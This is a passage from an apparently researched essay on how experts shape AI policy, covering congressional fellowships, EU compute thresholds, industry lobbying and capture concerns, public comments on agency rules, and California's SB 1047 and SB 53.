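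Another reply is that researchers and advocates are not interchangeable. People who enjoy months of solitary analysis may be poor at reading a politician's mood, so moving them into advocacy could harm research more than it helps advocacy. García Martínez partly disagrees, since some of ControlAI's best briefers have technical backgrounds. She agrees with Green-Lowe that advocacy needs more money, but the ratio of research to advocacy is not her main concern. She thinks research has to come first, and that briefing is a way of learning because sceptical politicians expose weak points in an argument.

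Segerie also cites research on voters in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Segerie infers that a single meeting with an official will do almost nothing, so the field needs many advocates who repeat the same message. But the same figure can be a reason not to add meetings, since it implies that each extra one achieves little. It is also doubtful that findings about voters apply to an aide who has asked for help with a bill.

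The congressional trial fits neither side neatly. Its researchers attended the meetings themselves, and trained staff found the offices, arranged the contact and explained the rules. Counting people by job title would separate the two groups, although the programme needed both. Wasil's experience suggests that this division also leaves out drafting. The aides he met asked for a few pages of bill text, not another report, and more meetings would not have supplied it. Green-Lowe would assign 10 to 20 percent of the field to this kind of drafting.

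## Mid-ranking officials and technical staff inside government

The aides who asked Wasil for draft legislation had an assignment but little idea how to carry it out. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, hears from many people in that position. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, he says they usually begin with "my boss wants to do something on AI". These aides then make many small decisions on their boss's behalf. Experts can try to influence those decisions from outside or by becoming aides themselves.

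### What mid-ranking officials control

Mid-ranking officials screen requests for meetings, but custom limits whom they can turn away. One of the 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that politicians more or less have to see lobbyists because a refusal looks like a snub. Offices are under no such pressure to meet an unknown researcher.

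Officials also write the memos that set out a politician's options. An aide told to do something on AI might suggest a hearing, a bill on deepfakes or a reporting rule for developers. If the aide doesn't understand licensing, or thinks it has no chance, the aide will leave it out of the memo, and the politician may never know it was an option.

Officials also write much of the wording of legislation. According to a negotiating paper from the Council of the EU (2026), politicians from the three EU institutions met on 26 March 2026 to discuss a package of changes to the EU's AI Act. They stated their priorities and gave the "technical level", meaning their officials, a broad mandate to work on the entire proposal.

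Once a policy is adopted, agency staff decide what its wording means in practice. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *The US AI policy landscape* gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, which specifies which chips and other items companies may sell abroad and to whom. The guide's rule of thumb for Congress, a judgement nobody has measured, is that committee staff usually matter more than staff in a member's personal office because committees rewrite bills and can kill them.

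Officials have limited influence over a superior with a firm view. They have the most influence when a question is technical and the politician has no strong opinion.

### A compute threshold from proposal to rule

One such question is how much training compute should bring an AI model under a law. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a crude proxy for what the model can do, but the developer knows it before release.

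Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test it, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Details like this are easy to get wrong. *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (The Star, 2024) gave the American figure in operations per second, which measures speed. In a legal text, that mistake would have exempted every model, because no computer runs that fast.

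Internal memos seldom become public, but enough EU documents are available to trace most of how the threshold was set. In December 2023, just after negotiators had agreed on 10²⁵, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) argued that it was too high, since only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. He proposed 10²⁴, which would have brought in GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said companies had wanted a higher figure. By the time Hacker objected, changing the number would have meant reopening the deal. The final law kept 10²⁵.

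The Act gave no figure for the more basic question of which models count as general-purpose, as the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out, so officials at the European Commission had to supply one. Their working paper of early 2025 suggested 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of that paper with the final guidelines. The guidelines, issued in July 2025, set the threshold at 10²³, the figure Tech Jacks Solutions gives in its compliance advice. Officials had raised the threshold tenfold in a few months without a vote by legislators.

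The two published versions show when the threshold changed, but not whose argument persuaded officials to change it. The Commission had invited written comments on the working paper and commissioned outside advice, including *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for its in-house science service, whose staff edited the series it appeared in. A higher threshold suits companies with small models, which then escape the rules, but officials could have reached the same figure on technical grounds alone.

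Officials can also affect a rule by leaving it unchanged. The Act lets the Commission update the 10²⁵ figure through secondary legislation. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged a revision, but the Commission had not committed to one. As the number of models above the threshold grows from the handful in 2023, the officials who apply it will need to know which ones deserve attention. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) wrote in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that governments would have to hire people who could interpret the test results of models above the threshold.

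### How experts get inside

US agencies often take months to answer a job application, and 80,000 Hours recommends fellowships partly because they bypass many of the usual hiring hurdles. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies, so an office can add a specialist without using its own budget.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known programme for AI. Its founder, Remco Zwetsloot, explained the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks in how policy works, then interview with offices until both sides agree on a match. Horizon pays them for a year or two of full-time work. In 2023 most earned a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates $70,000. Zwetsloot kept pay well below industry levels to attract people who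 would later accept a government salary. Horizon's job advert *Senior Program Associate* says it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, mostly in AI and biotechnology, with 35 more in 2026, and that a large majority of former fellows stay in public service.

TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. Its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, of whom ten work for individual members and five for committees. Nine have AI in their job descriptions. Fellows report to a senior staffer and do much the same work as other staff, according to an advert from TechCongress (2026). The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a similar fellowship since the 1970s.

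The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) instead trains people who already work in policy. Its *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* gave 20 conservative policy professionals eight weeks of part-time study in summer 2026. FAI has since renamed it the Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship and filled a winter 2027 cohort. Hammond says the shortage of technical talent is worst on the right, so this programme may reach offices that would not take a fellow from another programme.

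Experts can also join the government bodies that test AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, evaluates American and foreign systems and develops methods for measuring what they can do. Britain's AI Security Institute can pay above normal civil service limits to compete for staff, and the UK department responsible for AI brings in people from industry on year-long secondments. Former staff and affiliates of the research group GovAI and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* programme have worked at the British institute, the EU AI Office, the US Senate and the National Security Council.

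There is little direct evidence that any of these people changed a decision. One of the better examples comes from nuclear energy. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* credits at least two of the society's fellows, from different years, with work on the ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in June 2024. The society has an interest in crediting its fellows, but the example suggests that a bill can take much longer than a one-year post, so several fellows in turn can contribute to it.

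### Why cities ignored their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines whether government departments act on good evidence when doing so should be easy. Between 2015 and 2019, a team of behavioural scientists helped 67 departments in 30 US cities run 73 randomised trials of small changes to official letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. City staff had helped design each message, and the messages cost little to send. In 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues began asking every department whether it had used the tested version since.

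Departments adopted the tested messages in only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27 percent. How well a message had worked made little difference. Departments adopted 25 percent of the messages that had no effect or a negative one, 25 percent of those with a positive but statistically uncertain effect, and 30 percent of those that clearly worked. Experts had predicted 11, 23 and 47 percent, respectively.

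Whether the city already sent the letter mattered far more. Departments kept the trial's version in 14 of 21 cases (67 percent) when the trial had modified an existing letter, but in only 6 of 52 (12 percent) when it had created a new letter. Where a department did not keep the trial's version, the city had usually sent nothing further, because sending it was nobody's job. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities gained only a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting every message that worked.

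Trials were not randomly assigned to use an existing letter, so departments that already sent letters might simply have been better run. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same gap between departments of a single city, which makes that explanation less likely. The evidence on staffing is weaker. Adoption was 33 percent where the employee who had worked on the trial was still at the city and 19 percent where that person had left, but with so few trials the difference could be chance. City employees said that priority from their leaders would help most, and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options listed.

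These letters, like the Brazilian tax reminders, were easy cases. If routine can block even those, an expert in an agency should probably look first for a form, test or guideline that officials already use and change that. A fellow who invents a new procedure and leaves after a year has proposed something close to the kind of change that was adopted 12 percent of the time.

### The capture objection

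Critics question whose interests these experts serve. The best-known criticism is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), which targeted Horizon. Horizon began with nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its fellows worked for the three senators who worked most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation, and for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI developers. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on two congressional committees.

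The critics objected partly to the funder's priorities. Open Philanthropy worries about catastrophic risks from future AI, and Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that its network would divert Congress from present harms such as bias and misinformation. The foundation also had ties to companies that a new law would regulate. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's officers sat on Anthropic's board. Raji argued that licensing would entrench the leading companies, because few others could meet the requirements. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, said that fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their funder stands to gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman, wanted full disclosure of who was paying.

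Politico also reported that Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND, another Open Philanthropy grantee, said that the document was unfinished and that funders did not influence its analysis.

The report shows that fellows had access and that Open Philanthropy expected them to help draft legislation, but it doesn't trace any clause of a bill to a fellow. Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI, and the Senate commerce committee's fellow had worked largely on a semiconductor law. The feared outcome had also not arrived by February 2026, when *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that Congress had still not regulated AI "in any meaningful way".

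Companies also pay to educate aides directly. In May 2026 the nonprofit arm of a technology trade association flew a dozen congressional staff to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with Google, Nvidia, Dell and others. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that the guests included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI. Four days after their return, two House members published a 269-page draft law, which the trade association praised, that would require audits of large developers and bar new state AI rules for three years. Four days is too short to write a draft of that length, so the trip is unlikely to explain its contents, but it could have more influence on what the subcommittee does with the text.

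A large lobbying operation supports such trips. The 2025 totals for the first five companies below come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which uses Bloomberg's figures, and the last two come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million |
| Amazon | $17.89 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.10 million |
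| Microsoft | $9.36 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million |
| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million |

Transformer reports a higher figure for Google, $16.5 million. All the totals cover a company's lobbying on every subject, so they overstate what it spent on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady, of the consumer group Public Citizen, found 3,570 lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Companies or their trade groups were the clients in 82 percent of the lobbyist-client pairings. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

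Wei and colleagues call this effort capture only when it produces a policy that harms the public interest, so heavy lobbying alone does not qualify. In early 2024 they showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered for AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, funding academics in 10, and withholding or selectively releasing information in 9.

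One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, said that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have the data and the congressional office does not. The same person thought that offices with more technical staff were somewhat less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. That would give companies a selfish reason to fund such staff, but technical staff might also oppose extreme proposals because they are badly designed. Interviewees also described staff moving from government to companies. A top aide to the Senate majority leader moved to Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at the leader's first AI forum.

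Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US AI policy. Their main fear was weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Raji's worry about licensing. The study records the opinions of a small group, none of whom then worked for a company that builds general-purpose models, and its first author was a fellow at RAND. It is still some evidence against the simplest version of the Politico story, in which the leading companies want strict rules and pay for experts to write them. At least one leading company publicly opposed licensing at the time, because, as Clark of Anthropic put it, licensing "looks like picking winners".

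### The defenders' reply

Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, or steer fellows to particular offices. Horizon says it refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. Zwetsloot also said that people who have worked at AI companies do not necessarily favour them, since some become critics because of what they saw there. His claim about screening is weaker because Open Philanthropy wrote in 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, although it welcomed ideological diversity on the same page.

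The defenders' better argument is that an office without a fellow still has to learn about AI from someone, and companies are ready to help. Zwetsloot said that government needs its own specialists largely so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower it. Some defenders go further and justify the companies' own role. In *Debatable* (Chalfant 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says that governments are so far behind that they often don't know what to ask, and that rules written without industry's expertise could do harm. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, replies there that officials should collect information from companies without letting them write the rules.

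Chilukuri and Hauser could both accept a government that knew enough to check what companies told it. But the need for expertise doesn't settle who should pay for it. Congressional offices have good reason to take on technical people, but that doesn't justify hiding who funds them, so this defence doesn't answer Skaggs's demand for disclosure. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, generally approves of privately funded fellowships but asks in Transformer why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise it could hire itself.

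Congress once had its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which produced some 750 reports in 23 years at the request of committee chairs, under a board of legislators balanced between the parties. Republicans under Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995 to shrink government. In September, Moran (2026) called for its return in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, as Kosar and Zach Graves of FAI had in 2018. The OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million in today's money. Graves thinks a modern version would need closer to $100 million, which is less than four times what Meta spent on lobbying in 2025.

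Congress could instead expand the expert staff it already has. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, set up a technology assessment team in 2019 that has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kosar calls this "better than nothing". Other proposals would pay for more committee staff or create an office of specialists in regulation. Kosar thinks the obstacle is political, because voters believe Congress already has too many staff and few members will argue otherwise.

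A revived Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would not match the companies' engineers, and its longer studies could arrive after a vote. But Germany kept its equivalent office, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch. A permanent office would also keep its staff, whereas fellows leave after a year. Committees would receive reports they had requested, so the findings would be more likely to fit into work already under way.

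## Written comments on proposed rules

Anyone can send an agency a written comment, whereas few experts get a fellowship or a job in one. US law requires officials to consider comments on a rule they have proposed, but they don't have to consider what an expert tells them in a meeting.

### How notice and comment works

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the process for making rules with public comments, known as notice and comment. Suppose an agency wants AI developers to report serious accidents within 72 hours. It publishes the proposed rule and invites "data, views, or arguments" from anybody. An engineer might reply that developers usually need five days to find the cause of an accident, and attach supporting records. Agency staff consider the comments and publish a final rule, with an explanation that answers the significant ones. Anyone who thinks the agency broke the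 procedure can go to court. The agency must repeat the process to change the rule, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), so a clause that an expert gets into a final rule tends to last.

The duty to answer comments comes largely from judges. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains that for decades courts looked at an agency's responses when deciding whether its rule was arbitrary. In 2015 the Supreme Court went further and described responding as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act.

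Agencies also ask for comments before they have a proposal. Regulation Writers' *Regulatory Glossary* notes that they typically do this before they have done much research of their own. On AI, such a request is usually called a request for information. It binds nobody and doesn't oblige the agency to reply or to regulate. Wasil was helping to answer one in 2023. Answers can influence what an agency decides to work on, but an expert has no legal grounds to complain if the agency ignores their answer.

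The duty to consider comments also depends on the agency using notice and comment. *Access Denied* (Minovi and Choiniere, 2025) found that six science agencies skipped this procedure for 182 of roughly 600 final rules, or about 30 percent, in the Trump administration's first six months.

### What commenters send to agencies about AI

Tran and colleagues studied the evidence in comments on AI. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for terms such as "frontier model" and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets (each the file on a single proposal or request) that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response such as a report or guidance. The dockets came from ten agencies and included proposed rules and requests for information.

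These dockets had received 13,698 comments. The team removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with unreadable files and near-identical letters from mass campaigns. That left 2,664.

The team then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract each sentence that cited a source, along with its link, footnote or reference. In a test on 101 comments that the team had marked up by hand, the model found about 90 percent of the citing sentences, and about 82 percent of those it returned were correct. The team used software rules, a second model and manual checks to sort the sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites. Websites made up more than half of the 26,540 citations.

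The next table gives the number of citations in a comment as a multiple of the number in a business comment of the same length. The last two columns both count only research articles, for which Tran and colleagues report slightly different figures in different places.

| Commenter | All citations | Research, in the chart | Research, from the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
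| University | 2.40 | 8.16 | 7.84 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 3.39 | 3.47 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 5.57 | 5.56 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

For universities, the paper's text gives 7.84 and its chart gives 8.16. The coefficients in the appendix produce 7.84, so the chart probably comes from a slightly different version of the model. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because the chart's margin of error runs from 4.56 to 14.60. A bigger discrepancy is that the appendix lists 26 dockets behind these estimates, not 40, although it includes all 2,664 comments. The other 14 dockets apparently had no comments left after the exclusions.

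Preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review, made up 41.9 percent of the citations to research. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Of the 921 distinct preprints, 43.5 percent later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some of the rest were probably too recent to have done so. Comments therefore bring officials new AI research early, but officials have to judge much of it without the help of peer review.

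Just over half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8 percent of the 3,817 self-citations. These 38 came from both inside and outside industry: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions.

Tran and colleagues see little sign that industry captures AI regulators through comments alone. They looked for what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture, in which firms gain control of a decision through the volume and complexity of the technical material they submit. Citation counts are only partial evidence against it, because a company that describes its own accidents or test results may cite nothing, even though nobody else has the data. The team also left out supplementary attachments, where a firm would probably put its bulkiest material.

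Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supply but not what agencies change in response, because many of the proposals and requests had not led to a regulation.

### How often comments change a rule

Evidence on whether comments change rules comes from rules on all subjects, few of them about AI. Tran and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Alexander Love, who compared agencies' citations of comments with changes to the legally binding text of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the citations came with no change to that text.

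Some of the commenters presumably supported the proposal, and a comment that helps an agency resist opponents succeeds when the text stays the same, so that figure is not quite a failure rate. The remaining third doesn't prove influence, because the agency may have been planning the change anyway.

Two other studies report similar figures. In *DOCKET* (2026), Spangher, Peale and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies and used language models to match them with the agencies' replies. They could link only about 18 percent of them to a reply. Where an agency replied, it agreed with 25 percent of comments, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. In the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, Stuart Shapiro of Rutgers University found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised about rules with a large economic impact. Requests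 to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the policy succeeded much less often.

Spangher and colleagues also searched final rules for commenters' own words. Agencies had directly adopted wording from 10.8 percent of the comments on provisions they modified and 26 percent of the comments that matched provisions they added. Human reviewers confirmed about 80 percent of a sample of these cases. The 26 percent covers only comments that the software had already paired with a new provision because the two were alike, so the chance that an ordinary comment supplies a clause is far lower.

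Evidence from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) casts the most doubt on the influence of comments. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) broke 29 EPA proposals into 12,243 separate obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties. The EPA revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the others. Within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily addressed obligations, but the margin of error ran from 0.83 to 2.87, which includes no effect (a ratio of 1). The overall gap may exist partly because rules that attract many comments also change more for other reasons.

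Commenters had addressed only 684 of the obligations, yet the EPA revised more than 6,000. At least 89 percent of the revisions therefore concerned text that no matched comment discussed. Fan and Yao suggest that White House review, reconsideration within the agency, legal deadlines and the threat of lawsuits cause most changes. They probably undercounted the obligations that commenters addressed, because more than half of EPA comments arrive only as attachments and they recovered text from only a sample of these.

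### Why agencies cite comments they reject

An agency that expects a lawsuit needs to show a judge that it considered the main objections. The easiest way is to cite each one and explain why it disagrees. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record they can defend while keeping their freedom to decide. Love also finds that the comments they cite and reject come particularly from well-resourced groups, and those groups can best afford to sue. Shapiro similarly found that comments challenging a rule's legal basis drew much more detailed replies than other comments but rarely changed the policy.

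Holm and Goodwin (2025) found that organised interests tended to submit enormous comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later litigation. When an expert group lists its citations in a final rule as achievements, those citations may therefore show access rather than influence, and in some cases the agency may have cited the group because it was preparing to defend the rule against that group in court.

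A comment that persuades no one can still change a rule through the threat of a lawsuit. Cultural Heritage Partners (2026), a law firm that advises on adverse comments, explains that a court can strike down a rule because the agency left a significant comment unanswered. Agencies may drop a controversial part of a rule if they cannot write an adequate reply in time. Technical experts therefore have an advantage when they make a specific objection backed by evidence, such as proof that a required test does not measure what the agency thinks it measures. But this pressure works better for removing a requirement than for adding one, so it helps opponents of regulation more than supporters.

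### Whose comments count

Early studies found little evidence that business had more influence than other commenters. But with more data, Susan Webb Yackee, an American political scientist, and several colleagues found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. In a 2006 study, she and Jason Webb Yackee found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not.

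Fan and Yao could not find a clear difference between organisations and individuals within a single rulemaking, but they guessed which commenters were which from the titles of comments. The disagreement may also come from timing. Holm and Goodwin cite research showing that organised groups influence rules before the formal comment period as well as during it. A firm that has talked to an agency for a year may submit a comment asking for what officials already intend to do, and anyone comparing comments with final rules will attribute the result to the comment.

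In a 2024 survey of 115 former EPA regulators, however, Rachel Topazian and colleagues found that respondents valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Former officials have a professional reason to say that evidence persuades them, and the survey didn't check their answers against the rules they wrote. If such comments do persuade regulators, AI companies have an advantage even though they cite few sources, because they hold the data on their own systems. Academics can summarise the research but often cannot say how frequently a product fails.

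The number of comments seems to matter less. In *Lost in the Flood*, Balla, Beck and colleagues studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns at the EPA between 2012 and 2016 and found that the agency generally did not respond to them in its rules. In one exception, more than 1,000 relatives and carers of people with Down syndrome wrote to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, when it was considering limiting coverage of an Alzheimer's treatment. The agency then dropped its proposal to exclude people with the syndrome, according to *A review of public comments submitted to the Centers for Medicare*. Judge-Lord, who studied public pressure on agencies, thinks campaigns are most likely to work indirectly, by attracting members of Congress.

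Some experts will want a language model to write their comment. Spangher and colleagues had several models write comments on 558 dockets and compared them with the comments people had sent. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched a point that a human commenter had made. In comments from one of the models, GPT-5 mini, 60.3 percent of the points concerned procedure, compared with 15.7 percent for people, and only 5.1 percent opposed the proposal outright, compared with 30.4 percent for people. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in the test and may do better. But a model cannot supply unpublished data that its user doesn't give it, and the former regulators said they valued data.

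### Consultations that bind nobody

Governments outside the United States also consult on AI, often without proposing a rule. *Lost in Translation*, by Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson, compares consultations in three countries. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) gives the main results.

| Country | Submissions | Visible effect on policy |
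|---|---|---|
| Australia | 510 | Limited adjustments |
| United States | 326 | No clear changes |
| Colombia | 73 | No clear changes |

Academics, firms and policy insiders sent most of the submissions, partly because of the questions asked. The American consultation had 52 highly technical sub-questions. Colombia published its draft roadmap only two days before its consultation. All three governments only asked for views, whereas the EU had outside experts draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

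The Colombian government received only 73 submissions, so an expert who wrote to it probably had a good chance of being read. But the governments rarely explained how they used the comments, so Dür's warning about missing records applies more strongly here than in US rulemaking, where an agency must publicly answer significant comments.

What experts choose to write also limits what a consultation can achieve. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie and colleagues report a search of 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance for particular terms. "Cyber" appeared in 518 submissions, 32 discussed biological risks, and "superintelligence" appeared in 15. One mentioned "takeover", meaning AI systems seizing control from people. A word search misses anyone who described the danger in other terms, such as "loss of control", though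 Segerie says that fewer than 1 percent of submissions explicitly mentioned existential risk.

Some of this silence was deliberate. About ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, left every specific risk, even cyberattacks, out of their joint submission to an international consultation. They wanted the submission to help them gain access to officials, and feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the rest. Segerie's think tank had pushed for naming the risks. After two weeks it declined to sign and sent its own submission that named them.

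## Expert panels appointed by governments

Governments can also appoint a panel of advisers to answer a question, then decide what to do with the answer. California is the easiest AI case to trace because the state published the panel's report, the bills that came before and after it, and the legislature's account of what changed.

### The vetoed bill

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Outside auditors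 would have checked developers every year.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, publicly supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* that it would hurt academic research and developers who share their models openly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) also drew on the public debate, opening with a quotation from an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies.

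Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the state should regulate how companies develop such systems, because nobody can enforce limits on how people use them afterwards. On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that leaders in AI would help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

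### Mandate, members and drafting

Newsom chose Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) and Jennifer Tour Chayes (dean of computing at Berkeley) to lead the group. He asked them how California should support and govern generative AI, including what safeguards it needed. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) interpreted this as mainly a question about frontier models, and left out jobs and the environmental impact of data centres. They did not argue for or against any bill, which puts them closer to Pielke's honest brokers than to advocates, although their principles clearly favour transparency rules.

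The report has 23 credited contributors, all from Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie. They include Deborah Raji, who had criticised the Horizon fellowships. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, and 24 outside reviewers are credited with reading it. CalMatters (2025) expected the recommendations to be influential. More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft, and universities, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the comments.

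Some commenters said that AI companies were more open about safety than the tobacco and oil companies in the report's case studies. Others wanted an exact definition of an "adverse event", the kind of incident that developers would report. Some thought training compute thresholds were necessary, while others wanted the report to dismiss them more strongly.

The final version, published on 17 June, strengthened the warning against relying on compute alone, advised the state to start with a narrow definition of reportable incidents, and discussed protecting whistleblowers who are not employees. It also added new evidence of risk, taken from the companies' own tests. Bommasani and colleagues list these changes but do not name the commenters, so readers cannot tell whose comments led to them.

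### The two bills and the report compared

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The last column gives the most likely origin of each part, based on the texts.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Panel's report | SB 53 (signed) | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Compute as a first filter at most; caution about company-size thresholds | Models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | SB 1047 for compute, bargaining for the revenue figure |
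| Safety plan | Binding protocol, duty of reasonable care, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish safety practices | Publish a framework and follow it | SB 1047, recast as disclosure in line with the panel |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit from 2026 | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Bargaining |
| Incidents | Developers report within 72 hours | Developers must report, users may | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger; the public may report | SB 1047 for the duty, panel for public reports |
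| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Consider covering risks as well as law-breaking, and contractors as well as staff | Employees who handle serious safety risks | SB 1047, then bargaining |
| Updating the definitions | A state agency changes the compute threshold by regulation | Be able to change both the number and the measure | A state department sends the legislature yearly advice | Panel for the criteria, bargaining for the advisory status |
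| Shutdown capability | Required | Not among its principles | None | Lost after the veto |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's training compute cost, 30% for repeat violations | No figure | $1 million per violation | Bargaining |
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Planned | Not among its principles | Planned | SB 1047 |

### What came from the panel

The dates suggest that the panel influenced when Wiener expanded the bill. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the version he introduced in February 2025 was largely a whistleblower bill, and many people were waiting for the working group. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, he announced amendments on transparency. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the amendments would codify the panel's recommendations. Wiener told an Assembly committee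 that he had "incorporated aspects" of the report, according to a CalMatters transcript. He had an incentive to say so, because the governor who had vetoed his last bill had commissioned the report.

The wording of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives better evidence of the working group's influence. Its opening findings praise the group and repeat five of its eight principles almost word for word. The working group named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing as the key instruments of transparency, but the law's version of that principle leaves out third-party evaluations. Findings explain a law and do not bind anyone, so this copying mostly shows symbolic use of the group's work.

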